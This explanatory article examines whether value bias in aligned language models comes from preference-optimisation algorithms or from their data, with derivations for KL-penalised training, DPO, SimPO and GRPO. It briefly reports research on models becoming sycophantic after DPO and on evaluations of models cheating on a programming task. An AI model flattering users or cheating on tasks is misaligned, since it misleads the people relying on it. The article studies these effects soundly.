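# How to test whether value bias in aligned language models comes from the training algorithm or from its inputs

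## The two explanations and the training process they concern

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a passage continues by training on a large amount of text. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit human preferences. Researchers call this further training alignment. Aligned models tend to lean to one side on value questions, where people disagree about what ought to happen rather than about facts. A value tilt is a systematic lean of this kind, measured against a stated zero point.

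The death penalty is one such question. In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of six commercial models on political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported that the models from OpenAI and DeepSeek gave arguments against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Across all the questions, 80% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 70% from DeepSeek V4 Pro contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. The Post capped answers at 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

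A larger study that used a different measure found a similar lean. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions on controversial issues, then had them rate answers without knowing which model had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval of GPT 5.4's default answers was 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Claude, Gemini and Llama showed smaller gaps in the same direction, and Grok showed almost none. But on school vouchers and constitutional protection for hate speech, most of the models' default answers got higher approval from the conservative side.

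This pattern has two competing explanations. The first is that the training algorithm, which turns people's preferences into changes in the model, would produce a value bias even if those preferences were perfectly representative. The second is that the algorithm passes on a bias from its inputs, meaning the prompts, the candidate responses, the preference labels, the raters who supply those labels and the written guidelines the raters follow.

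Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the first explanation in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for aligning a model using human ratings. They argue that the standard procedure has a bias of its own, which would persist even if the scores that guide training captured human preferences exactly. In their simplest case, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. The first response earns a slightly higher score, so a procedure that only maximises the score will produce it every time, even though the raters were almost evenly split. To prevent this, real training also keeps the model close to the one it started from, but doing so carries over any bias in that starting model.

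Neither mechanism favours particular political values. In the 51% case, training would strengthen a model's opposition to the death penalty if most raters oppose it, and its support if most raters support it. This is amplification, in which the model leans further towards the majority view than the data do. The brake produces prior retention, in which the trained model keeps the starting model's lean even when the preference data go against it. Both differ from a content tilt, in which the algorithm pushes towards particular values regardless of its inputs. Xiao and colleagues do not claim a content tilt. Someone who blames "the algorithm" for left-leaning chatbots needs either to show one or to explain where the majority or the starting model got its lean.

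### From web text to preference labels

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model becomes the base model by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The base model's bias depends on which texts the developer collects, and Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that such data tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. Because the base model exists before alignment starts, its bias is separate from the inputs to alignment, but it can be mistaken for an effect of either those inputs or the training algorithm.

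In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The case for inputs is strong here. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets and classified the resulting answers as supportive, neutral or opposed on questions such as whether to stop immigration. WildChat contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and 72.3% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. After training on WildChat, a small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, with the rise complete within the first tenth of the training steps. After training on Alpaca, the same model's probability of a neutral answer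 barely changed, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, and the stances were a by-product.

The SFT model then usually writes two or more candidate responses to each prompt for people to compare. It can introduce a bias at this step by leaving out responses that some people would prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, others a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, raters can almost never choose it, so recruiting devout raters would make little difference. Drawing candidates from several models may not help much either, since all 21 that Zhang and colleagues surveyed leaned the same way.

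Raters now read the candidates and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, which makes a preference pair. Their choices depend on who they are and what instructions they receive. A guideline that asks for the more compassionate answer, for example, could favour one side on the death penalty without mentioning it. Even trained raters disagree a good deal. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier projects, covering disagreement both among raters and between raters and researchers. If the dataset keeps only the majority's label for each pair, the minority's labels are lost before optimisation begins. Bhatia and colleagues point out that developers of widely used datasets often generate the responses with one model and score them with another instead of using human raters.

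### From labels to scores

A reward model turns preference pairs into a score for any response, including responses that no rater has seen. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and the 51% majority in the earlier example corresponds to a lead of only 0.04. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

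Fitting the reward model is part of the algorithm, and it can introduce bias in more than one way. The formula gives each answer one score for all raters. If half the raters always choose the answer that supports the death penalty and half always choose the one that opposes it, the two answers earn equal scores, just as they would if no rater had a preference, and the division between raters is lost. The reward model also learns whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected responses, which may not be their values. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two popular preference datasets, Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs differed in features such as length, tone and writing style, with very little value gap, or difference in the values the two responses express. If the better-written answers happened to come more often from one side, a reward model could learn to prefer that side by accident.

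### Four ways to optimise

The last stage of training, preference optimisation, changes the language model itself. Four methods recur in the experiments on value tilt.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes prompts, a reward model and a reference model (usually the SFT model) as inputs. The model in training generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO shifts probability towards the high-scoring answers in small steps. Without a constraint, this would over-exploit quirks in the reward model. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, and a number called β sets its strength. This penalty is the brake from the two-response example. If the SFT model nearly always opposes the death penalty, every step towards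 support increases the KL penalty, however the raters voted.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses preference pairs and a reference model, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers. It scores an answer by how much the answer's probability has grown relative to the reference model. DPO then puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model to make the raters' choices likely. It subtracts no explicit penalty, but the score still depends on the reference model.

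Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model and needs only the preference pairs. It scores an answer by the average log-probability of its tokens under the current model, so that length alone does not determine the score, and trains the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin. Training still starts from the SFT model, so a bias in that model can persist even though no penalty keeps the trained model close to it.

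Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), like PPO, trains on answers the model writes during training. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. GRPO uses this average in place of the second network that PPO normally needs to predict the expected score. GRPO commonly keeps a KL penalty. If every answer in a group opposes the death penalty, GRPO has no supportive answer to reinforce, even if the reward model would have scored one highly.

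Bhatia and colleagues trained the same starting model with PPO, DPO and SimPO on identical preference data with a deliberately wide value gap, and the resulting models took different stances. This establishes that the algorithms differ in how far they move a model, but not that any of them pushes it towards a particular value regardless of the data.

Evaluation comes after training and can show a bias that training did not cause, because someone has to choose the questions, the scorer and the zero point. An answer that gives both sides of the death penalty equal space scores zero if zero means balance, but left of zero if zero means American public opinion. Stray and colleagues observe that nobody has argued that either the midpoint of a political test or the distribution of public opinion is "neutral". Scorers also make errors. The automated judge that Zhang and colleagues used to classify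 values agreed with manual labels between 80% and 91% of the time, depending on the language and the value. If the remaining errors fell mostly on one side, they would look like bias in the models.

### The older dispute over "a data problem"

Machine learning researchers had this argument earlier, mostly about images. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to identify an activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Women were the cooks in 67% of the training photographs of cooking and in 84% of the model's predictions. Balancing the data did not remove this amplification. The experiments in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) found just as much of it after each gender appeared equally often with every activity or object, perhaps because photographs contain other, unlabelled cues to gender. The argument became public in June 2020, after a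 program for sharpening blurred faces turned a pixelated image of Barack Obama into a white face. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, collected the replies. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on fairness in AI, objected that one cannot reduce harms to dataset bias, and El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that a program minimising average error and one minimising median error could produce different numbers of white faces from the same population. LeCun answered that he considered data the primary source of bias in modern systems but not the only one, and listed the objective function among the others.

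The best-known statement against the data-only view is *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, a 2021 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, which calls the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset "surprisingly sticky". FinRegLab, a research group on financial regulation, summarises two of her examples: training length and the use of differential privacy, a technique for protecting individual records, can both affect accuracy for groups that are scarce in the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, Hooker also argued that fixing bias through the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes cause harm and to have complete labels for them. Later work made it harder to accept either explanation in full. In the controlled experiments of *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), the strength of amplification correlated with the model's capacity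 and overconfidence but also with the amount of training data, and it changed during training. Some apparent amplification also came from the way the comparison was made. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) found that the image generator Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes considerably, but most of the effect disappeared once they accounted for the difference between training captions, which often state a person's gender, and their test prompts, which did not.

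### Why the answer matters

Developers already have a reason to remove value bias. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and companies have since tuned their models against neutrality tests, as Stray and colleagues recount. A company cannot tell from a good score which part of its process produced the bias, and the available repairs work on different parts.

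Suppose 60% of a rater pool opposes the death penalty and the algorithm turns any majority into near-unanimity. The developer recruits new raters until opposition falls to 52%, but the model's answers barely change. After a little more recruiting, opposition falls below 50% and the model switches to near-unanimous support. At no point do its answers reflect the mix of views that the recruiting was meant to supply.

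A new algorithm has the opposite limitation, because it does not correct bias in its inputs. Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a term that makes the model's answers follow the proportions implied by the reward model. Their measure of mismatch between the answers and those proportions fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for one language model and from 1.16 to 0.68 for another. But if the raters saw only answers against the death penalty, or if nearly all of them preferred such answers, the reward model would be one-sided, and an algorithm that matched it more closely would reproduce that bias more closely too.

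## Turning the dispute into a comparison that can fail

The claim that the algorithm causes a model's value tilt can mean that training produces a content tilt, that it amplifies a majority, or that it retains the lean of the starting model. Any of the three could explain why a chatbot argues against the death penalty more often than for it, but they predict different results when a developer trains again with the inputs reversed.

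Suppose raters chose the answer opposing the death penalty in 60% of pairs, and the developer then trains a second model on data in which 60% of choices go to the supportive answer. Amplification predicts that the second model will support the death penalty in more than 60% of its answers. If the starting model opposed the death penalty, prior retention predicts a weaker response to the new data, since some of that opposition survives training. A content tilt towards opposition would also weaken the response, so reversing the labels cannot distinguish it from prior retention. To tell them apart, the developer also has to repeat the training from a starting model that supports the death penalty. The lean will then switch to support if it was retained from the starting model, but not if it came from the content.

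Of the three, only a content tilt could appear after training a neutral model on balanced data, because amplification needs an imbalance in the data and prior retention needs one in the starting model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this case in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers, and trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers. After training on an even mixture, most of the models agreed with the two groups about equally often. That counts against a strong general push towards either group, although an average over many questions could hide opposite pushes on individual issues.

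### Training twice on mirrored labels

Labels are the easiest input to reverse exactly. An experimenter can take a set of preference pairs, each with one response that supports the death penalty and one that opposes it, and create a second version with mirrored labels by swapping chosen and rejected in every pair. The experimenter then trains the same starting model separately on each version, with the same settings and number of steps.

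Write T(+) for the tilt after training on labels that favour support, and T(-) for the tilt after training on the swapped labels. Two sums separate what the runs have in common from what they do not:

Part that follows the labels = [T(+) - T(-)] / 2

Part that does not = [T(+) + T(-)] / 2

The tilt is the share of supportive answers minus the share of opposing ones, so it runs from -1 to +1 and is zero for an even split. Suppose the starting model has a tilt of +0.10, and training takes it to T(+) = +0.50 on one set of labels and T(-) = -0.20 on the other. Half the difference, 0.35, is the part of the tilt that changes sign with the labels, and half the sum, 0.15, is the part that stays the same under both sets. The model already had 0.10 of that 0.15 before training, which leaves 0.05 to be explained.

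With only the first run, a researcher would have seen the tilt rise from +0.10 to +0.50 but could not have told how much of the increase came from the labels. The second run, with the labels swapped, shows that most of it did. If the swapped labels had instead left the model at +0.40, the part of the change that follows the labels would have been only 0.05, and the model would have moved towards support even though every label favoured opposition. Anyone who blamed the labels would then have had to give up that claim for this experiment.

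The calculation does not detect amplification. Suppose a neutral model goes to +0.60 on one set of labels and -0.60 on the other. Half the sum is zero, so the whole tilt follows the labels. But if only 60% of the labels in each set favoured the majority side, the tilt in the data was just 0.20 (60% minus 40%), and training tripled it. The algorithm then contributed to the size of the tilt, even though the labels determined its direction. To detect this, researchers need to compare the model with the proportions in its data, as Liu and colleagues did. They counted a result as amplification when the model's agreement with a group was further from 50% than the group's share of the data was, in the same direction. They found amplification in all three base models on questions that the training data covered.

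### What the remainder could be

Subtracting the starting tilt of 0.10 assumes that all of it survived training, but how much survives depends on the training method. When Liu and colleagues further trained models that already favoured one party on balanced data, SFT brought them back to roughly equal agreement with the parties, while DPO left them close to where they had started. If training erased part of the starting tilt, the unexplained part is larger than 0.05.

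A second pair of runs can measure this. Suppose they start from a similar model with a tilt of -0.10, and half the sum comes to 0.05 instead of 0.15. A change of 0.20 in the starting tilt has moved the result by 0.10, so half of the starting tilt remains. The original model's tilt of 0.10 then accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.15, which leaves 0.10 unexplained. This reasoning holds only if the two starting models differ in little besides their tilt.

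Whatever its size, the remainder has at least four possible causes, one of which is the algorithm. The objectives of PPO and DPO contain no term about the death penalty, so the algorithm could favour one side only through some feature of language that tends to go with that side. For instance, a method that favoured short answers would favour whichever position takes fewer words to defend. New responses would remove the effect if defences of that position were shorter only in this dataset, but if they were shorter almost everywhere, the algorithm would in practice favour that position.

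The algorithm may also interact with the starting model. If nine in ten of a model's answers support the death penalty, GRPO has few opposing answers to reinforce, so swapped labels may move the model less than the original labels did. The same algorithm would produce the opposite imbalance in a model whose answers mostly opposed the death penalty at the start.

Responses of unequal quality could have a similar effect. Swapping the labels does not change the responses, so if the supportive ones are better written, the dataset that favours opposition also rewards worse writing. The two datasets then differ in more than the value they favour. Some real preference data contain very large differences in quality. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. The chosen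 responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of the size. Swapping those labels would train a model to write like the weaker one.

The remaining possible cause is error in the measuring instrument. This error has to change during training, because an error that adds the same amount to every measurement also affects the starting tilt and disappears in the subtraction. Liu and colleagues found a clear case of a changing error. Before SFT had taught their base models the answer format, the models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions. A starting tilt measured then would have reflected the order of the options, so the researchers left the base models out of their analysis of values.

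### Why log-odds are the better scale

In the worked example, a change of 0.10 counts as equally large anywhere on the scale, which is misleading near the ends. Suppose the starting model supports the death penalty in 90% of its answers, a tilt of +0.80. Labels that favour support can raise the tilt by at most 0.20, while the swapped labels could lower it by as much as 1.80.

Now suppose the two sets of labels are equally effective, so that one triples the odds of a supportive answer, from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, and the other divides them by three, to 3 to 1. The tilts are then +0.93 and +0.50. Their average is about 0.71, which is 0.09 below the starting tilt of +0.80. A researcher could mistake this drop for a push towards opposition, but it occurs only because the scale has an upper limit.

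Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid the problem. Odds of 9 to 1 have log-odds of 2.20. Tripling the odds adds 1.10 to the log-odds and dividing the odds by three subtracts 1.10, so the average of the two results is still 2.20. Log-odds also suit the way training works, because the difference between two responses' scores in the Bradley–Terry model is the log-odds that a rater will choose the first over the second.

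If the original example has no neutral answers, tilts of +0.10, +0.50 and -0.20 mean that 55%, 75% and 40% of answers were supportive. The log-odds are 0.20, 1.10 and -0.41. Half the difference between the last two is 0.75 and half their sum is 0.35. Subtracting the starting value of 0.20 from 0.35 leaves 0.15. These numbers are on a new scale, so their sizes can't be compared with the earlier ones, but there is still a remainder, which the limits of the scale do not explain.

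The same limits affect measures of amplification. The amplification score that Liu and colleagues use can reach 0.40 when 60% of the data favour one group but only 0.10 when 90% do, so a lower score in the second case does not necessarily mean weaker amplification.

Log-odds also have drawbacks. They are infinite if every answer falls on one side, and researchers commonly fix this by adding 0.5 to each count. Log-odds leave out neutral answers too, so a model that becomes neutral on most questions can keep the same log-odds between support and opposition. Researchers should therefore report the share of neutral answers separately.

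### Why released checkpoints cannot decide the matter

Some developers release a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each stage of training, so a researcher can measure value bias at every checkpoint and look for the stage where it changes. This takes less compute than training a model twice, but SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning usually use different data, so each new stage changes the method and the data together. Each stage also starts from the model the previous stage produced. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which compares checkpoints of the earlier OLMo 2 for another purpose, cautions that such comparisons do not isolate the effect of any one training objective.

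In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, traced the values of Olmo 3 in this way. They tested the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model at each stage of training, which consisted of pretraining, two rounds of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each of the 43,960 test queries involved an implicit choice between two of 265 values. An automated judge compared Olmo's answers with sample answers that favoured or opposed each value, and the researchers used the results to rank the values at every stage.

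The ranking changed most during the second round of SFT and during DPO. It changed less in the first round of SFT and least in reinforcement learning, perhaps because that stage rewarded only answers that a program could check. Values that the researchers classed as safe, such as responsiveness to trauma, rose during SFT and fell after DPO. The fall may not be due to DPO as a method, because the SFT data included examples meant to teach safety and the DPO stage used different data. Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data rarely changed the values set by SFT, whichever of three methods they used, but their models, data and test were also different.

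Other work on Olmo 3 shows that the data can matter even when the method stays the same. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* found that the rate at which the model sycophantically agrees with its user more than doubled after the DPO stage. But DPO on only the pairs from the large and small Qwen models produced a higher rate than DPO on only the other half of the data, in which a GPT model had judged the pairs.

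*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on different data. The paper measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity in SFT and another 4% in DPO. The Instruct version had lost 38% by the end of SFT and lost another 23% in DPO. A researcher who studied only Instruct would blame DPO far more than one who studied only Think. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, however, because SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think model.

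The training method can matter too. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that DPO improved the Think model, while further SFT on the chosen responses from the same dataset lowered its scores on every evaluation task. The inputs were not fully matched, because SFT used only the chosen half of each pair. The scores also measured capabilities, so the result cannot be extended to values, but the design is closer to what the dispute requires than a comparison of checkpoints is.

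The MATS researchers also tried to predict the changes in Olmo's values from the training data and the model as it was before each stage. Accurate predictions would strengthen the case that the bias comes from the inputs. The researchers represented each training example by the gradient of the training loss, the model's internal activations, or a numerical summary of the text's meaning, then estimated how strongly each dataset pointed towards each value. Most predictions were better than chance, but the researchers call their results "somewhat inconclusive". Much of the success may come from how readily a model refuses requests, because several of the tested values tended to rise and fall with refusals. The weak predictions are not evidence that the bias comes from the algorithm either, since the researchers suspect that their approximations were too simple.

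One failed prediction shows how a test with mirrored labels could mislead. The researchers trained Olmo with DPO on a dataset in which the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but it still became less safe. Their explanation is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own. Swapping the labels would keep the same answers in the dataset, so Olmo might become less safe in both runs. The calculation would then count that shift as independent of the labels, even though it came from the inputs.

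Leaving out whole training stages has the same weakness as comparing them, because both change the algorithm and the data together. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared the results with the production models. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and responses to 50,000 user prompts. The later stages therefore seem to add little overall to these traits, unless they have effects that cancel out. But the experiment cannot separate the effects of the later methods from those of their data, or the effect of the SFT algorithm from that of the SFT data. The paper does not extend its finding to other model families.

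Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing SFT examples that show undesirable behaviour often works surprisingly poorly. This failure does not rule out the data as the source of the bias, because training examples can pass on a value without expressing it. Liu and colleagues trained small models on answers that larger, politically biased models had given to tasks such as school mathematics. The small models picked up some of the bias, although the tasks included no explicit opinion questions.

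The MATS researchers ran one comparison with swapped labels. They trained two copies of the SFT version of Olmo, one on a sample of its DPO data and the other on the same pairs with chosen and rejected reversed. The original labels made Olmo less safe, and the reversed labels made it safer by a larger amount. The researchers conclude that it was easier to reinforce the safety Olmo had learned in SFT than to undo it. That would be an interaction with the starting model, but a content tilt towards safety in DPO would produce the same imbalance. They would need to repeat both runs from a model that started out unsafe to tell which it was.

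## What the mathematics predicts for each training method

Training with a KL penalty has an exact best solution, so a researcher can calculate before training what lean the model should end up with. The calculation needs three quantities: how often the reference model gives each answer, how the raters divide between the answers, and the penalty strength β.

Take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, whose scores are r(A) and r(B). Let q be the reference model's probability of giving A and p the trained model's. The best p is the one that maximises

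p × r(A) + (1 - p) × r(B) - β × [p ln(p/q) + (1 - p) ln((1 - p)/(1 - q))].

The first two terms add up to the average score, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the reference model. At the maximum the slope with respect to p is zero, which gives

ln(p/(1 - p)) = ln(q/(1 - q)) + [r(A) - r(B)]/β.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, r(A) - r(B) is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. Undoing the logarithms leaves

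output odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

Suppose the reference model gives A 80% of the time, so its odds on A are 4 to 1. Raters prefer B by 60 to 40, so their odds on A are 2/3. At β = 1, the output odds on A are 4 × 2/3, or 2.67, and the trained model still gives A about 73% of the time. Setting β to 0.1 raises the preference odds to the tenth power, which makes them 0.017. The output odds on A fall to 0.07, and the model gives B about 94% of the time. With the same method and data, changing β can therefore determine whether the trained model keeps the reference model's preference for A or amplifies the raters' majority preference for B.

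The trained model still retains the reference model's lean at the lower β setting. If the reference model had been evenly split, the trained model would give A only 1.7% of the time instead of 6%. In log-odds, training keeps the whole starting lean at every β and adds the raters' lean multiplied by 1/β. At a β of about 0.23, the starting lean happens to offset the amplification of the raters' lean, and the model gives A 40% of the time, matching the raters. On a question with a different starting lean, the same β would not produce a match.

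*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent rule and puts the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1 and with a neutral reference model, an 80% majority becomes 99.9999% of the answers. At these values, amplification should be the normal result. But β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models often overfit their data, and β may then partly correct the scale of the scores. Values of β also can't always be compared directly across papers, because some, including *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), use β for what is 1/β here.

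### Which methods share this target

PPO approximates the optimum just derived, and DPO has the same target. DPO's score for an answer is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Setting the gap between two scores equal to the raters' log-odds gives the same formula. When a dataset holds a single label for each pair, or only the majority's label, the recorded split is 100 to 0. The preference odds are then infinite, and the optimum gives the losing answer no probability, whatever the value of β.

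SimPO has a different target. Its score is c/L times an answer's log-probability, where L is the number of tokens and c is a constant. For two answers of equal length, and leaving out the margin, the best fit is

output odds = (preference odds)^(L/c).

The reference odds no longer appear in the formula, so complete training would erase the starting lean. The exponent can also be very large, such as 25 for 50-token answers with c = 2. The margin adds further amplification. A margin of 1 raises the score gap that best fits a 60–40 split from 0.41 to 0.73.

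GRPO subtracts the group's average from every score. This does not change the best solution, so with a KL penalty GRPO has the same target as PPO. But in its original form, GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. If every A answer earns one score and every B answer another, this division removes the effect of the gap's size, so a 51% majority pushes the model as hard as a 90% majority.

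### Preference collapse and the matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a trained model virtually disregards one side's preferences. A small β can cause this. They calculate that at β = 0.1, any answer that more than 70% of raters prefer gets over 99% of the output. A lopsided reference model can also cause it, even at β = 1. If the reference model gives A 99% of the time and 60% of raters prefer B, the trained model still gives A 98.5% of the time, so it virtually disregards the majority. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if the reference model gives an answer zero probability, no β can make the trained model produce it.

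In experiments on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt and found that the reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one of them. The reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is responsible, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. The finding is therefore weaker evidence about values, since a model can give a particular 200-word defence of the death penalty a negligible probability and still defend the death penalty in half its answers. To measure a value tilt, researchers have to add up the probability of every answer on each side.

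Replacing KL divergence with another penalty from the same family, the f-divergences, does not solve the problem, because the optimum still multiplies the reference probability by some function of the score. Xiao and colleagues show that KL has one advantage over the rest of the family. Its function is exponential, like the Bradley–Terry formula, so at β = 1 a neutral reference model gives the raters' exact proportions. The other penalties distort those proportions even under these conditions.

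Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model from the penalty. Their matching regulariser subtracts ln p(y), the logarithm of the trained model's probability of the answer y, from the score. On average this rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its answers. The same calculation now gives output odds equal to the preference odds, so A gets 40% wherever the model started. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other regulariser does this, apart from variations that leave the optimum unchanged.

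The regulariser amounts to a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every possible string of tokens the same probability. Most such strings are gibberish, and OPT-1.3B trained this way reached a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is, where lower usually means more fluent) of 2,344, against about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues apply the matching term only to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keep the ordinary KL term for the rest. This restores fluency but again uses the reference model as a filter. If the SFT model almost never writes a religious reply, the regulariser will not correct this.

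The conditional version can serve as a comparison arm. The experimenter trains two copies of one SFT model with the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and changes only the regulariser. Any difference in tilt beyond the variation between repeated runs is an effect of the regulariser. If both copies tilt equally, the KL penalty is probably not the cause. The arms can also differ in response length, which could produce a false difference in a length-sensitive evaluation. In the Llama-2-7B runs at β = 1, responses averaged 108 tokens with the KL penalty and 254 with one version of the matching term. Entropy was also lower with that version, at 0.79 rather than 1.05, although the matching term is supposed to reward entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on fewer responses.

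Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, allows a finer comparison. It splits the KL penalty into two parts: a reward for entropy with weight α, and a pull towards the reference model with weight β. The optimum is

output odds = (reference odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives the standard method. With α fixed, changing β alters only the influence of the starting model. Changing both in proportion alters only the influence of the raters. For the worked case, the predictions are:

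| Training objective | Output odds on A | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone, no penalty | 0 | 0% |
| KL penalty or DPO, β = 1 | 4 × 2/3 | 73% |
| KL penalty or DPO, β = 0.1 | 4 × (2/3)^10 | 6% |
| Matching regulariser | 2/3 | 40% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 4^0.1 × 2/3 | 43% |

Slocum and colleagues got their best results at settings between the standard method and full proportionality, because quality dropped when α was large. They also defend amplification on the grounds that overweighting the majority removes noise if raters disagree mostly because they make mistakes. That argument is reasonable when raters judge which of two summaries is more accurate, but it does not apply to the death penalty, where the minority has not made a mistake.

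### How a mixed group of raters becomes one ranking

The scores can reproduce any split between raters when there are only two answers, but usually not when there are three or more. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer from the pool. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a score that can take any value for each answer, and a small penalty on large scores that guarantees a unique solution. The theorem determines the order of the scores but not the distances between them.

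Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fit scores rank the answers by how often they actually win. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a Borda count of 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for a count of 0.7. C's count is 0.2. B has the highest count, although A would win a majority vote against either of the other answers.

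Without the small penalty, the fitted scores in this case are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. KL-penalised training on these scores, with a neutral reference model, produces a model that gives B 51% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 0.1. Someone who looked only at the trained model would conclude that training had amplified a majority preference for B that the raters don't have.

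Although nobody ranks C first, its presence can change whether A or B wins. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. If C makes up more than a fifth of the candidates drawn for comparison, B overtakes A. Halpern and colleagues warn that this can easily happen by accident, because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and each copy counts as another candidate. A batch of paraphrases of C could thus change which of the other two answers the model learns to give.

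The winner also depends on how developers record the labels. Many reduce the votes on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head contests they win, and A comes first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit rules for combining preferences. In this example, the rule and the candidate pool together determine the winner. An experiment that changed the raters and let the pool change too could not show which change caused the result.

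### What a single score leaves out

Majority preferences sometimes have no consistent order. If three equal groups rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that scores can put the majority's choice ahead in every pair if and only if there is no such cycle. Under the paper's model of how people rank things, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows, even with as few as three raters.

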